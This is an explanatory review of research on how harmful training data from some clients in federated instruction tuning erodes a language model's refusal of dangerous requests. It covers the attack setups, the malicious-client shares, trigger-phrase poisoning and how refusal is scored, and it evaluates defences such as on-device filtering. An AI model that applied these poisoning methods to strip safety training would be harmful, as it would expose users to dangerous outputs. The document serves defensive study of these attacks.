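# Safety degradation in federated instruction tuning of large language models

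## How federated instruction tuning works and how refusal is measured

Federated instruction tuning lets many people or organisations train one language model together without pooling their data. Instruction tuning is further training on pairs of instructions and responses, which turns a model that only continues text into one that follows requests. Each participant, or client, keeps its own pairs and trains a copy of the model on them. The clients send the resulting changes to a central server, which averages them into a shared model and sends it back to everyone.

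Chat models normally refuse dangerous requests because they were trained to, and further training can weaken this behaviour. Since 2024, researchers have shown that a minority of clients with harmful examples can make the shared model much less likely to refuse, and that data unrelated to safety can do the same under some conditions. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulations with open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The scores below describe those models, not the leading commercial models of 2026.

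### One round of training

The method goes back to McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, who worked at Google and wanted to learn from what people type and photograph on their phones without collecting it. Training runs in rounds. For language models, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFedLLM*, a software framework that later safety studies build on, divide a round into four steps:

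1. The server sends the current model to the clients available for that round, usually a random sample.
2. Each of these clients trains its copy for a fixed number of steps on its own data.
3. Each client sends its trained parameters back.
4. The server averages them, and the average becomes the starting model of the next round.

In step 2 the model receives an instruction and the response so far, and training raises the probability it gives to the next word fragment of the response. Only the response counts towards the loss. The loss doesn't depend on whether the response is harmful, so a client whose responses explain how to commit burglary runs the same procedure as a client whose responses are recipes.

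The simulations are small. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, used ten clients with 500 examples each and drew three of them at random in each of 100 rounds. Each selected client trained for ten steps on batches of 16 examples, or 160 examples per round, and the average client took part in 30 rounds. Noh and Baek (2025), in *Responsible Federated LLMs via Safety Filtering and Constitutional AI*, used 20 clients with 1,000 examples each, with five taking part in each of 50 rounds.

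The standard rule for step 4 is FedAvg, short for federated averaging. If $S_t$ is the set of clients in round $t$, $n_k$ the number of examples client $k$ holds, and $\theta_k^t$ the parameters it sends back, the new shared model is

$$\theta^{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} p_k\,\theta_k^{t}, \qquad p_k = \frac{n_k}{\sum_{i \in S_t} n_i}.$$

Suppose a parameter is 0.40 when the round begins, and three clients with 500, 300 and 200 examples train it to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.80. FedAvg weights the clients by how much data they have, so their weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the new value is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.50. Averaging the clients' updates, the changes they made to the parameter, gives the same result. The updates are +0.10, −0.10 and +0.40, and their weighted average is +0.10. The client with the least data contributed 0.08 of that because FedAvg doesn't limit how far a client can move the model.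 Robust aggregation rules try to limit the influence of bad updates. The weights also cover only the clients in that round. If ten clients have equal datasets and three take part in a round, each of the three has a weight of one third, although it holds only a tenth of the total data.

McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging two neural networks gives a working network, using two digit-recognition networks that were each trained on a different 600 images. The average was bad when the two had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it had a lower error over the full training set than either original network. FedAvg also uses a shared starting point, giving every client the same model at the start of each round.

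Sending all of a language model's weights back and forth would be very expensive, so clients usually train a LoRA adapter. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving the pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ as it is and learning a correction to it as the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d$ by $r$ and $A$ is $r$ by $k$, where the rank $r$ is a small number. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 32, the full matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers and the pair holds 262,144, or 1.6 percent. $A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so the correction is zero at first and training begins from exactly the original model. In a federation each client receives the frozen base model, and after that only the adapters travel. In one configuration Ye, Wang and colleagues counted 4.2 million trainable parameters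 against 6.7 billion frozen ones, about 0.06 percent. (They write the product as $AB$, with the letters swapped.)

The simplest systems average the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately, which gives a different result from averaging their products. For example, if the matrices were single numbers, with $B = A = 1$ at one client and $B = A = 3$ at another, averaging them separately would give 2 × 2 = 4, while averaging the products would give (1 + 9) / 2 = 5. According to *CFLoRA* (Ma, Fang and colleagues, 2026), this error grows as clients' data differ more, and it may also grow with the number of local training steps.

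### What the server sees, and why organisations take part

The server receives the clients' adapters and, for FedAvg, also needs each client's example count. It has no access to the instructions or responses, so it cannot directly check the counts.

McMahan and colleagues argued that this protects privacy because an update can never contain more information than the data behind it and usually contains much less. The server can also discard each update after using it. But they pointed out that an update to a simple model based on word counts can still reveal exactly which words a user typed. Some federations therefore add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the updates. OpenFedLLM follows the standard training process partly to stay compatible with the protocol.

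In federated instruction tuning, the server cannot search the training data for harmful examples and delete them, as a company training on its own data could, because the data stays with the clients. Unless the clients screen their own data, the server can look for signs of harmful examples only in the updates they send and in the finished model.

Hospitals and banks hold text they are not allowed to share, and a single institution often has too little of it to train a good model alone. Ye, Wang and colleagues tested whether federated tuning helps with financial sentiment analysis, the task of labelling the tone of financial text. They split 10,000 examples among 50 simulated clients. A model trained on one client's data averaged 69.9 percent accuracy over four tests, and the FedAvg model averaged 79.1 percent. But a client can do worse with the shared model. When the same researchers trained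 a shared model across four clients from different fields, it scored 0.805 on a finance test, while the finance client's own model scored 0.834.

The hardware demands are modest for an organisation, since 100 rounds took one to two hours per client on a single graphics card. Training on phones is harder, because a model with billions of parameters strains their memory and their network connections are intermittent.

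Ye, Chai and colleagues point to three industrial software packages from 2023, one by the company FedML and the other two being FATE-LLM and FederatedScope-LLM. They ran each of their own safety experiments, with all its clients, on one consumer graphics card rather than in a live federation. Noh and Baek, from Samsung Electronics and the University of Tokyo, simulated theirs on four data-centre cards.

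### Where refusal comes from

Whether the shared model refuses depends on what the clients' examples contain. The table shows the three kinds that matter here, with examples based on those Ye, Chai and colleagues give.

| Kind of data | Instruction | Response | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal data | How do I hack into someone's phone? | That is illegal, and I can't help with it. | Aligned data |
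| Harmful data | How do I hack into someone's phone? | The first steps of a method | Unaligned data, red responses |
| Safety-neutral data | How can I convert 200 US dollars to euros? | An explanation of exchange rates | Normal data |

Ye, Chai and colleagues define "aligned" data as refusal data in their formal section, but elsewhere in the paper they also use the word for ordinary instructions with helpful answers.

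A pretrained base model has learned to continue text but has not been specifically taught to decline requests, so it has to learn refusal from examples. Ye, Chai and colleagues start from such a model, the base version of Meta's Llama2-7B. It learns to refuse from the honest clients' data, which consists of logs of real conversations with chatbots. When trained on the LMSYS-Chat logs with no malicious clients, the model gave a recognisable refusal to 82.88 percent of harmful test requests.

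An experiment by Ye, Wang and colleagues also shows this dependence on data. They started with a deliberately "uncensored" model, which followed instructions but had received no safety training. It refused 15.58 percent of the harmful requests. After federated training with FedAvg on pairs of preferred and dispreferred responses, some of them about safety, it refused 39.04 percent.

Chat models already refuse harmful requests before federated tuning, but how often they do so varies widely. In *SALAD-Bench*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) put a large set of harmful questions to dozens of models. They judged 96.51 percent of the answers from Llama-2-7B's chat version safe, compared with 44.46 percent for Vicuna-7B, another open chat model of the same size. Noh and Baek start from Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which refused 99.6 percent of their harmful test requests before any federated training.

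"Refusal loss" can mean that a model loses refusal behaviour it already had, or that it learns less of it than it otherwise would have. Noh and Baek's experiment shows the first kind. Every client held 30 percent harmful examples, and the model's score fell from 99.6 to 72.5. The experiment by Ye, Chai and colleagues shows the second. Three of ten clients trained only on harmful data, and the final model scored 49.81, compared with 82.88 for the federation without them. This 33-point gap is the difference between two separately trained models.

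A federation that starts from a base model can end up with weak refusal even without an attacker if its clients' data contain few good refusals. When Ye, Chai and colleagues replaced one set of honest conversation logs with another, the safety score from a trained judge fell from 66.15 to 43.27 percent. A low score from a base-model start therefore means little unless it is compared with the same federation's score without the harmful clients. When training starts from a chat model, the natural comparison is that model before federated tuning.

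### How researchers score refusal and helpfulness

Most of these scores come from AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful instructions. The tester sends each instruction, unaltered, to the model and decides whether the answer is safe. The attack success rate is the percentage of instructions that the model answers harmfully, so a lower rate is safer. It equals 100 percent minus the safety score.

AdvBench is a fairly crude test. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) found that 24 of AdvBench's 520 prompts ask for bomb-making instructions, so that one topic accounts for almost 5 percent of a model's score. The requests are also blunt, and a good chat model refuses nearly all of them, so a score of 99.6 cannot show whether one well-trained model is safer than another.

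The Rule score is computed by searching each answer for stock refusal phrases. An answer that contains one counts as safe, and any other answer counts as unsafe. The list in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) includes "I'm sorry", "I apologize" and "As an AI", but also "I cannot" and "I do not", which appear in all kinds of text. This method needs less compute than the other methods and gives the same result every time.

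Phrase matching misclassifies answers in both directions. It counts an answer that apologises and then explains the crime in full as safe, an error that *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) lists in its description of a 30-phrase matcher. With a list like the one above, it would also count a scam letter containing the words "I cannot wait to meet you" as safe. It counts gibberish and refusals in unusual words as unsafe. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, calls the method a weak proxy because an answer can avoid refusing and still contain nothing useful to a criminal.

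Souly and colleagues compared phrase matching with human ratings of 1,361 answers, on a scale from 0 (no harmful help) to 1. Scores from phrase matching were 0.484 too high on average. The answers came mostly from jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a request to get it past a model's training and which produce a lot of rambling. The error is probably smaller on plain requests, but it still occurs. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Vicuna-7B 50 unaltered AdvBench requests. Phrase matching counted 15 successful attacks, a trained classifier counted 2, and a larger language model with a written scoring guide counted 12.

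The main alternative in the federated studies is the MD-Judge score. MD-Judge is a language model that Li and colleagues fine-tuned to label question-answer pairs as safe or unsafe. They compared judges by F1, a number from 0 to 1 that is high only when a judge catches most unsafe answers and raises few false alarms. MD-Judge scored 0.818 on their own test set, while phrase matching scored 0.058. MD-Judge labelled 83.72 percent of answers correctly on HarmBench, a benchmark from other researchers.

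Li and colleagues trained MD-Judge partly on BeaverTails, a public collection of safe and unsafe answers, and Ye, Chai and colleagues take harmful data for their malicious clients from the same collection. MD-Judge might therefore be unusually good at spotting answers in that style, which would exaggerate the damage. The results give little sign of this, because the MD-Judge score was even lower when the malicious clients used freshly generated harmful data (11.35 percent, against 25.96 percent with BeaverTails).

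MD-Judge and phrase matching can disagree widely about the same model, so their scores are not directly comparable. After federated training on WildChat, another set of conversation logs, with no attackers present, Ye, Chai and colleagues report a phrase-matching (Rule) score of 79.04 percent and an MD-Judge score of 43.27 percent, or 411 and 225 of 520 answers. At least 186 answers must therefore contain a refusal phrase but count as unsafe under MD-Judge. The model may have apologised and then helped, or MD-Judge may have mislabelled real refusals; the two percentages don't show which. MD-Judge can also be the more lenient method. After realignment, which is further training of the combined model on refusal data, one attacked model scored 77.31 percent on Rule and 84.23 percent on MD-Judge.

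Better judges exist, but all of them make errors. Mu compared six automated judges, not including MD-Judge, with human labels. The best one matched the human labels on 92.3 percent of one set of answers.

Testing only one answer per request can make a model look safer than it would be for a user who keeps trying. When Nguyen and colleagues took one answer to each of their 50 plain requests, Llama 2-7B gave no harmful answers by any of their three scoring methods. They then drew 100 answers to each request at an ordinary randomness setting and counted a request as a success if any answer was judged harmful. The attack success rate rose to 100 percent by phrase matching, which counted some incoherent text as harmful, and to 50 percent by the scoring guide.

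A model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score, so researchers also measure helpfulness. The usual test is MT-Bench, a set of ordinary two-turn conversations in which a strong language model, often GPT-4, rates each reply from 1 to 10. Ye, Chai and colleagues use only the first turn, so their scores are not comparable with scores that cover both turns. In one of the earlier OpenFedLLM runs, the first replies averaged 4.65 and the second replies 2.03.

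MT-Bench does not test refusal, so a good score on it is not evidence of safety. In the LMSYS-Chat experiment with BeaverTails as the harmful data, the attack lowered the Rule score from 82.88 to 49.81 but the MT-Bench score only from 4.19 to 4.14, so an operator who monitored only helpfulness would not have noticed the attack. Noh and Baek, by contrast, saw the MT-Bench score fall from 6.8 to 2.7 along with refusal. Their model had become worse at answering anything, and because they scored AdvBench by phrases alone, some of the answers they counted as harmful may just be poor text without an apology.

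## Harmful data from a minority of clients

A client that wants to weaken refusal in the shared model can join the federation, train in the normal way on harmful requests paired with responses that comply with them, and send back the result. It doesn't have to break into the server or tamper with the training software. Ye and colleagues published the first study of this attack in 2024. Their malicious clients choose their own training data but otherwise follow the same steps as the honest clients and never edit their updates.

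Malicious clients can damage a model that other people will use by joining the federation, since the server sends the averaged model to every client. They also benefit from the honest clients' data, which the shared model has learned from. Someone who only wanted harmful answers could train a private copy of an open model instead.

Harmful examples are easy to obtain. Ye and colleagues took one set from the public BeaverTails collection, keeping answers that human annotators had marked as unsafe, and generated the other with an open chat model.

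### Three malicious clients in ten

The main experiments use the federation from the previous section, which starts from the base version of Llama2-7B. It has ten clients with 500 examples each, and three randomly chosen clients train in each of 100 rounds. Seven of the ten clients are honest and hold chatbot logs from either LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. The other three are malicious and hold only harmful data. All ten clients train LoRA adapters of rank 32.

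Because clients are drawn at random, the strength of the attack varies from round to round. On average, about 29 of the 100 rounds include no malicious client, 52 or 53 include one, 17 or 18 include two, and one includes all three. Each client in a round has a third of the weight, so the malicious clients outweigh the honest ones in fewer than a fifth of rounds.

This was enough to remove most of the refusal that the model would otherwise have learned. The table gives the results under plain FedAvg. Higher scores are better in every column.

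| Honest clients' data | Malicious clients' data | Rule score | MD-Judge score | MT-Bench, first turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | No malicious clients | 82.88 | 66.15 | 4.19 |
| LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | 49.81 | 25.96 | 4.14 |
| LMSYS-Chat | Model-generated | 43.27 | 11.35 | 4.19 |
| WildChat | No malicious clients | 79.04 | 43.27 | 4.75 |
| WildChat | BeaverTails | 38.65 | 12.31 | 4.54 |
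| WildChat | Model-generated | 30.58 | 5.78 | 4.40 |

With LMSYS-Chat as the honest data, MD-Judge classified 344 of the 520 answers as safe when there was no attack, 135 after the attack with BeaverTails, and 59 after the attack with generated data. The WildChat federation started with a lower MD-Judge score and lost fewer points, but its losses were proportionally larger. Ye and colleagues also scored the answers with a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer, and that score fell in all four attacks.

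The attacks hardly changed helpfulness. The largest drop in the MT-Bench score was 0.35 on a ten-point scale, and one of the four attacks did not change it.

In their abstract, Ye and colleagues write that the attack can "reduce safety rate by 70%", but the largest absolute fall in their main tables is 54.8 points, from 66.15 to 11.35 on MD-Judge. The relative falls on MD-Judge range from 61 to 87 percent, so the 70% may be relative. Two drops quoted in their discussion, 37.50 and 52.50 points, are slightly off, since the scores in their table give 39.61 and 54.80.

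The result held when Ye and colleagues generated the harmful text with two other open models. Each time, the MD-Judge score fell sharply while helpfulness stayed about the same. In another federation, where half of each honest client's data was programming exercises, the MD-Judge score fell from 42.12 to 7.50, and the share of problems the model solved on a standard programming test fell from 17.07 to 14.63 percent.

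Larger federations were just as vulnerable when the share of malicious clients stayed at 30 percent. The MD-Judge score fell from 55.96 to 11.35 with 15 malicious clients among 50, and from 54.62 to 9.42 with 30 among 100. The MT-Bench score fell by about 0.3 points in both cases.

Ye and colleagues tested only Llama 2 in their June 2024 preprint, which they listed as a limitation. For the 2025 conference version they added Mistral-7B, another open model of about the same size. With LMSYS-Chat as the honest data and BeaverTails as the harmful data, Mistral-7B's Rule score, which measures refusal by matching phrases, fell from 89.81 to 45.77, while Llama 2's fell from 82.88 to 49.81. They give no MD-Judge scores for Mistral-7B, so the comparison rests mainly on phrase matching, although the reward model's scores also fell.

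### How the loss grows with the malicious share

Ye and colleagues also varied the number of malicious clients from one to four out of ten, using WildChat and BeaverTails. The Rule score was 79.04 with no malicious clients, 54.81 with one, 36.15 with two, 38.65 with three and 34.04 with four. A single malicious client lowered the score by 24 points, although the server would have picked that client in only about 30 of the 100 rounds. A second lowered it by another 19 points, and adding more made little difference. The small rise from two clients to three is probably noise.

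*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on two newer models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. It kept the ten clients with 500 examples each, the three clients per round, the 100 rounds and the method of building the data. It used smaller LoRA adapters (rank 8) and had GPT-5-mini grade the MT-Bench answers, so its helpfulness scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

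The next table gives their MD-Judge scores under FedAvg. For each model, it includes the least and most damaging pairs of datasets at a 20 percent malicious share.

| Model | Honest data | Harmful data | 0% malicious | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | 75.77 | 20.77 | 14.81 | 7.31 | 7.69 |
| Llama3.1-8B | WildChat | Model-generated | 52.69 | 6.54 | 5.77 | 5.96 | 4.42 |
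| Qwen2.5-7B | LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | 96.15 | 66.92 | 44.23 | 39.81 | 24.42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WildChat | Model-generated | 95.77 | 32.31 | 26.35 | 25.58 | 15.38 |

The runs without malicious clients give a rough idea of the noise in these figures. The choice of harmful dataset makes no difference to these runs, so Tao and colleagues in effect scored each clean federation twice, once for each dataset. The two MD-Judge scores never differ by more than 1.2 points, so the difference between 7.31 and 7.69 is too small to be meaningful. The attacked runs may be noisier, since the damage depends partly on which clients the server draws, but a fall of 55 points is far outside that range.

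For Llama3.1-8B, the first two malicious clients do most of the harm. In the first row of the table, they lower the score by 55 points, while the next three together lower it by only 13. The later drop is smaller partly because the score is close to zero and can't fall much further.

The mix of examples may also explain it. Chat logs contain mostly ordinary requests, whereas all of a malicious client's examples are about dangerous ones. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten clients holds 500 examples and that 5 percent of an honest client's examples, or 25, are refusals. With one malicious client, the federation would hold 500 harmful examples and 225 refusals, so 69 percent of the training examples about dangerous requests would teach the model to comply. That share would rise to 83 percent with two malicious clients, 90 percent with three, and 95 percent with five. A minority of clients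 would then supply most of the training on dangerous requests, and each additional malicious client would change the mix less than the one before.

Qwen2.5-7B loses refusal more gradually. In the third row of the table, two malicious clients lower its score by 29 points and the next three lower it by another 42. This is probably because it had a stronger tendency to refuse before the federation began. Its score without attackers is about 96 whether the honest clients hold LMSYS-Chat or WildChat, which suggests that its refusals came mostly from earlier training and not from the clients' logs. The equivalent scores for Llama3.1-8B are about 76 and 53, so that model seems to depend much more on the honest clients' data. Even so, Qwen2.5-7B's scores fell to between 14 and 24 when half the clients were malicious.

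This difference matters when a server can identify only some of the malicious clients. If it cut their share from 40 percent to 20, the BeaverTails and LMSYS-Chat runs suggest that Qwen2.5-7B's score would rise from about 40 to 67, recovering roughly half of what it had lost. Llama3.1-8B's score would rise from about 7 to 21, compared with 76 without an attack, so halving the share of malicious clients would help it little.

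The Rule metric, which relies on phrase matching, misses some of this damage. With half the clients malicious, Llama3.1-8B trained on LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails scored 45.77 on Rule but 7.69 on MD-Judge. The one-to-four-client experiment by Ye and colleagues reports only Rule scores, so safety may have kept falling after those scores levelled off at around 35.

Which harmful data is worse depends on the score used. When half the clients were malicious and the honest ones held LMSYS-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B had a lower Rule score with BeaverTails (39.04) than with model-written data (48.27), but a lower MD-Judge score with model-written data (13.65) than with BeaverTails (24.42). The MD-Judge scores alone suggest that model-written data is the stronger attack, but the Rule scores make that conclusion unwise.

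The loss of safety did not show up in helpfulness scores here either. For Llama3.1-8B with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, the MT-Bench score rose from 2.72 with no malicious clients to 3.34 when half the clients were malicious.

### Share or number

Every share of malicious clients tested in these experiments did harm, but the smallest was a single client in ten. The experiments also cannot separate the effect of the share of malicious clients from the effect of their number. Ye and colleagues raised the number of attackers to 30 when they moved to 100 clients, so it remains unknown whether three malicious clients would do as much damage among 97 honest ones as among seven.

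*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) used centralised fine-tuning to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. The experiments mixed different numbers of poisoned examples into different amounts of clean data. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, and adding more clean data made little difference. If the same were true of federated training, recruiting more honest clients would do little to reduce the harm.

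The result may not carry over to a federation. The trigger phrase appears only in the poisoned examples, so the model never learns from the clean data to refuse a request that contains it. In a federation, the honest clients' refusals and the harmful examples answer the same kind of request, without a trigger phrase, so they have opposing effects on the model.

FedAvg also shrinks each client's contribution according to its weight in the round, whereas centralised training applies every step in full. A few attackers in a large federation would also seldom take part. If three of 100 clients were malicious and the server drew three clients per round, about 9 percent of rounds would include an attacker, compared with 71 percent if three of ten clients were malicious.

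However, one result from the centralised work suggests that federated training could be more vulnerable. In a separate experiment that continued a model's pretraining, Souly and colleagues found that putting many poisoned examples in each batch made the attack less efficient. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data. A malicious client provides such steps, because it trains on only harmful examples for ten steps in a row. None of these studies tested whether this increases vulnerability, and the averaging at the end of the round may cancel the effect.

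### Chat models that already refuse

A company would more likely start from a chat model that already refuses harmful requests than from a base model like Llama2-7B. *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2024) tested four such chat models: Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

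Li and colleagues used a federation of 15 clients, of which none, one or five were malicious. All 15 took part in every round. The honest clients held either medical exam questions or mathematics problems, and the malicious ones held unsafe examples from BeaverTails. An OpenAI model judged the answers to harmful requests. The authors report attack success rates, where higher is worse, and caution that the judge is only approximate.

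Before training, all four models had attack success rates below 4 percent. By round 20, the rate was above 70 percent in most LoRA runs. The medical and mathematical training itself may have caused some of the rise, since it can weaken refusal without an attacker, but Li and colleagues saw the steep increases especially when malicious clients were present. The developers' earlier safety training therefore gave little protection.

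The experiments also included two much smaller kinds of adapter. (IA)³ learns scaling factors for some of the model's internal signals, and the other adjusts only the model's normalisation layers. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, LoRA trained 40 million parameters, (IA)³ 0.6 million and the normalisation method 0.3 million. Attack success with the two smaller adapters was usually between 40 and 60 percent by the end of training.

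Choosing a smaller adapter therefore offers little protection. A rate of 40 percent is still ten times the models' starting rate, and the smaller adapters were also worse at the federation's intended task, answering medical questions. In runs without malicious clients, LoRA improved accuracy on these questions for all four models, while the other two methods improved it for some models and lowered it for others. An adapter that can learn more medicine can apparently also learn more harmful behaviour, but the three methods also change different parts of the model, so size may not be the only cause.

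The honest clients' data strongly affected the outcome. In one set of runs, Li and colleagues trained Phi-3.5-Mini for 20 rounds with three malicious clients and twelve honest ones, using LoRA and plain averaging. Attack success on AdvBench rose from 1.3 percent to 83.5 percent when the honest clients held medical questions, to 77.5 percent when half held medical questions and half mathematics, and to 49.5 percent when all of them held mathematics.

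Li and colleagues do not explain the gap. Training on mathematics alone also cut the model's accuracy on medical questions from 56.9 to 26.2 percent, so the model may have become worse at writing anything except maths solutions, and that would include harmful answers. If so, the 49.5 percent figure reflects lost ability more than a remaining tendency to refuse.

Honest clients still benefited from the training despite the malicious ones. In the run with medical questions, accuracy on those questions rose from 56.9 to 64.5 percent, while the attack success rate rose above 80 percent. A hospital that tested the finished model only on its own exam questions would have seen the improvement but missed the loss of safety.

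The speed of these attacks is harder to compare with the earlier experiments. Li and colleagues had each client train for 50 steps per round with a learning rate of 0.001, while Ye and colleagues used ten steps and a learning rate that began at 0.00005, a twentieth as large. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the parameters, so Li and colleagues' models could change much more in a round. Their malicious clients also took part in every round. A federation that trained less per round, or included malicious clients less often, might take longer to reach the same rates.

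### After the malicious clients leave

Li and colleagues used three of their chat models to test whether the harm fades after malicious clients leave, since further honest updates might push the model back towards its old behaviour. Nine honest clients trained on medical questions, alongside three malicious clients for roughly the first five rounds. The honest clients then continued alone for five or six more rounds.

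By the end of the attack, the success rate was as high as 57 percent on AdvBench and 65 percent on JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests. It changed little in the later rounds, after the attackers had left and only honest clients took part.

This makes sense because the honest clients were training on medical exam questions, which contain no refusals and so don't teach the model to refuse again. Honest clients with chat logs, like those in the experiments by Ye and colleagues, would supply at least some refusals and might repair part of the damage. But the malicious clients in those experiments never left the federation, so the results don't show whether the model would recover.

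Five or six rounds may also be too few to reveal a slow recovery. In their pretraining experiments, Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger phrase, then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The effect faded slowly, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. In the federated test, each honest client trained for only about 300 steps after the attackers left.

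The evidence so far suggests that the shared model remains damaged after a malicious client is removed. If the server's operator saved a copy from before the client joined, they can restore it, but they lose the updates honest clients have made since. Otherwise, they have to retrain the model to refuse harmful requests.

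## Clients who do not know their data is harmful, and filtering on the device

A client can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests without intending to. Suppose a company trains on two years of logs from its customer chatbot, and in a few hundred of those conversations the chatbot explained how to do something dangerous. Training makes those answers more likely, just as it would if a malicious client had chosen the same examples.

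It may not matter much which clients hold the harmful examples either. If every client took part in a round and made one training step on all its data, FedAvg would produce the same model whether three clients held all the harmful examples or ten clients held a few each, because it would average the same gradients (the parameter changes computed from each example). Clients normally take many steps before averaging, so the two arrangements can produce different models. Ye and colleagues gave all the harmful data to three clients in ten, while Noh and Baek made 30 percent of every client's data harmful. The overall share is the same, but the two studies used different language models, so their results don't show which arrangement is worse.

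In *FedDetox*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the accidental case "unintended data poisoning". They treat each client's dataset as a mixture of clean and harmful examples and assume the client doesn't know which are which. The harmful ones might come from unfiltered web pages, private chat logs or saved jailbreak prompts. Some come from innocent activity, such as a developer asking a chatbot about vulnerable code.

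### Why excluding clients is a poor answer

Excluding a malicious client loses no useful data if all its examples are harmful, but an unwitting client also holds good examples. Removing one of Noh and Baek's 20 clients would discard 700 good examples along with 300 harmful ones, and the data of the other 19 would still be 30 percent harmful.

The server would also have trouble choosing which clients to exclude, because many rules for rejecting updates assume that most clients are clean. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, tested this assumption with honest clients that unknowingly trained on examples that teach a model to give a planted response whenever a trigger appears. Two of the three defences they tried worked while fewer than half of the clients held such examples, but all three failed when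 most clients did. Hidden triggers are a different problem from refusal loss, but in both cases the server may have no clean majority to compare a client with.

Each client runs a filter on its own device before training, so its private text stays there. The filter checks individual examples rather than whole clients, so the client's good examples still contribute to the shared model.

### A test with 40 percent harmful data

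Zhu and colleagues tested such a filter on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a chat model small enough that it might run on phones. Their federation had ten clients, two of which trained in each of 100 rounds, using LoRA adapters of rank 8. The dataset contained about 16,000 prompts, 40 percent of them harmful.

The clients trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses two answers to each prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

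$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the frozen copy assigns to it. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the copy. Nothing in the formula identifies the safer answer, so the model learns to favor whichever answer the labels mark as preferred.

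Zhu and colleagues made part of their harmful data by swapping the labels in hh-rlhf, a public collection of human preferences, so that the worse answer became the preferred one. For the rest, they took requests that a safe model should refuse from SORRY-Bench and paired them with answers that comply. This data is probably more harmful than what an unwitting client would hold, because an ordinary chat log may contain a harmful answer but rarely also contains a safe answer marked as worse.

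The filter, also called FedDetox, checks each prompt. When it flags one, it makes a standard refusal the preferred answer and the original harmful answer the rejected one. The table gives the results in percent.

| Test | Original model | Trained without filter | Trained with FedDetox |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, attack success | 10.8 | 30.8 | 14.0 |
| Role-play jailbreaks, attack success | 83.6 | 78.5 | 74.8 |
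| Automated jailbreaks, attack success | 67.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts answered | 24.0 | 44.0 | 25.0 |
| XSTest, safe prompts refused | 7.2 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| TruthfulQA, score (higher is better) | 46.9 | 33.9 | 38.9 |

On AdvBench, the harmful data nearly tripled the attack success rate, and the filter prevented 16.8 points of the 20-point rise. Results were similar for the automated jailbreaks, in which a program keeps rewriting a request to get past the model's refusals. The role-play jailbreaks are a poor measure of the harmful data's effect, because they already worked on 83.6 percent of attempts against the original model and worked slightly less often after unfiltered training.

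Training on refusals could make a model refuse too often. XSTest checks for this with harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The model trained with FedDetox refused 5.6 percent of them, fewer than the original model's 7.2 percent.

The filter did less for truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the model scored 45.8 after training on the harmless data alone, 33.9 with the full mixture and 38.9 with the filter, so the filter recovered less than half of the loss. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the harmful data also contained false or deceptive statements. A safety filter would miss a false answer to a harmless question, and replacing an answer with a refusal teaches the model no facts. Scores for other abilities changed less. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 56.8 with harmless data, 53.5 with the mixture and 55.4 with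 the filter.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the AdvBench test with the base version of the model. Its attack success rate was 62.8 percent before training, and after training it was 58.7 percent without the filter and 15.8 percent with it. The base model had little tendency to refuse before training, so FedDetox was mostly teaching refusal rather than preserving it.

### Fitting a safety classifier on a device

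The usual tool for this job is a safety classifier such as Meta's Llama Guard 3, a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Its 8 billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. *HarmAug* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2024) points out that phones such as the iPhone 15 and Pixel 8 Pro have 6 to 12 gigabytes of memory, and an app can usually use only a small part of it.

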